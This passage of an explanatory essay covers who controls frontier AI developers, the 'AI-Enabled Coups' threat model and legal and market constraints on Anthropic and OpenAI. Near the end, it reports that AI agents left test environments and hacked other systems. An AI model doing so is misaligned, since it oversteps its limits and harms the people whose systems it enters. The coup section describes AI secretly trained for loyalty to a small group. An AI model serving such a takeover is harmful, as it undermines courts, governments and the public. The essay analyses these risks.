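The trust's power does not expire. The trust has five seats, one of them empty, and its members include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. They also have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they can affect Claude mainly through the directors they choose (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic as long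 as enough of them stay, because they and the employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

### OpenAI and the limits of legal control

Under the structure OpenAI announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (October 2025), the non-profit OpenAI Foundation has the formal power to appoint and remove every director of the company, OpenAI Group. At the time, the Foundation owned about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation keeps its right to choose the board even if the company sells new shares and these percentages fall. But almost all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves.

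Legal control gave OpenAI's non-profit board little practical power in November 2023. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and investors had no vote on the decision. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

An AI developer depends heavily on people who can resign, so whoever has the employees' loyalty has a kind of veto. Anthropic's trust could face the same difficulty if its directors tried to replace a founder whom the staff supported. Likewise, 50.1% of the votes might not be enough to keep founders in control if they lost the staff's support. This protection would weaken if AI took over the researchers' work, because their leaving would then harm the company much less.

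### How AI could help a few people seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a lead in AI could give a small group control of a country. In the past, people who seized power needed the cooperation of many others, especially soldiers and officials, who could refuse or raise the alarm. If AI can do the work of those people, a small group no longer needs their consent.

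The argument depends on four things happening:

1. AI becomes better than the best human experts at work such as cyberattacks, weapons design and military strategy.
2. A few people control this AI. They might have exclusive access to it, order it to obey them above everyone else, or secretly train it to be loyal to them before others start using it.
3. They turn this control into physical or political power, for example through military equipment that runs on their AI or by hacking other people's systems.
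4. Courts, employees, rival developers and other governments fail to notice or stop them in time.

Commercial success makes several of these steps easier. Revenue pays for the compute that improves the models, and sales to governments put the models inside the institutions that a coup would have to control. Even if no company comes to dominate the market, a lead of a few months could be enough, because the group has to use it successfully only once. If AI could also automate AI research, that lead might grow much larger before anyone outside the company knew.

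If each step had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have about a 6% chance. At 20% each, it would have a 0.16% chance. Small disagreements about the steps can therefore lead to very different estimates, although even a 0.16% chance would be alarming for an event this serious.

Institutions may slow or stop this process. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organizational change will limit how fast it transforms society. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and researchers found better ways to run them. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They note that factories took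 decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would leave no group with exclusive control. They see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended work. When they asked frontier AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. If agents cannot do such research, one developer is less likely to turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

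Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon replace soldiers and officials, since armies and ministries would have to agree to it. It is less reassuring about hacking, because hackers don't need anyone's permission to use AI. A model's secret loyalty could also go undetected while institutions slowly adopted the model. Wide availability prevents exclusive control, but it also lets more small groups attempt attacks that once needed large teams. Kapoor and colleagues say that institutions need serious reforms to cope and that resilience is the most neglected defense.

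The disagreement depends largely on whether one group could get so far ahead that institutions had no time to respond. In October 2026, public models from three companies scored almost the same, so nobody had exclusive control of the most capable AI unless a developer was hiding a much better one.

### What has constrained developers so far

In the wealth models, even a small regular tax stops fortunes from concentrating without limit. Governments don't tax AI capability this way, so any limit on a leading developer has to come from its suppliers, its customers or the law.

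Suppliers have slowed developers down. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and a few cloud companies own much of the capacity that developers rent. Anthropic had to pay extra to get compute at short notice in 2026. But unlike redistribution of wealth, paying suppliers does not spread a leader's gains among its smaller rivals. Much of what Anthropic spends goes to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which are already among the richest companies in the world.

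In March 2026, the Pentagon penalized Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time, so the military still had a leading supplier.

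The courts have disagreed about the designation. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under another law, ruling that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that would have stopped military contractors from doing any business with it. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the remaining designation in a 2-1 decision. The majority accepted the Pentagon's concern that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation.

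Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling would let the government punish US companies that refuse Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

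Anthropic lost military business because of the designation but kept its restrictions. It also continued to grow, and its revenue run rate roughly tripled between the end of March and the end of October. The order against military contractors could have done far more damage, since many large companies sell to the Pentagon.

The dispute also complicates the argument about coups. Anthropic's restrictions give a private company some control over military operations, but they are also an obstacle to officials who want to use AI against their own citizens. A government strong enough to discipline a developer can therefore prevent power from concentrating in the company while making it more likely to concentrate among officials.

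State officials have limited how investors could gain control of an AI developer. OpenAI planned to end its non-profit's control of the company, but abandoned the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have legal authority over the non-profit.

The European Union has stronger legal powers than it has yet used. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, that would be under $140 million in 2026 but at least $1 billion in 2027. Losing access to the European market could cost much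 more. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other systems.

US state laws mostly require developers to disclose information. California's SB 53 has required published safety frameworks and incident reports since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). At its October run rate, Anthropic brings in that much revenue in six or seven minutes. Illinois will go further in 2028 by requiring annual independent audits, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Disclosure can help others notice a dangerous concentration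 of capability, but none of these laws limits how large a developer can become.

The November 2026 elections could lead to stricter limits. Voters opposed data centers in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures counted by CNBC, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). These votes may restrict where suppliers can build, though developers can look for sites elsewhere. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and strong AI legislation is now much more likely, according to Transformer. Any new federal law would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.
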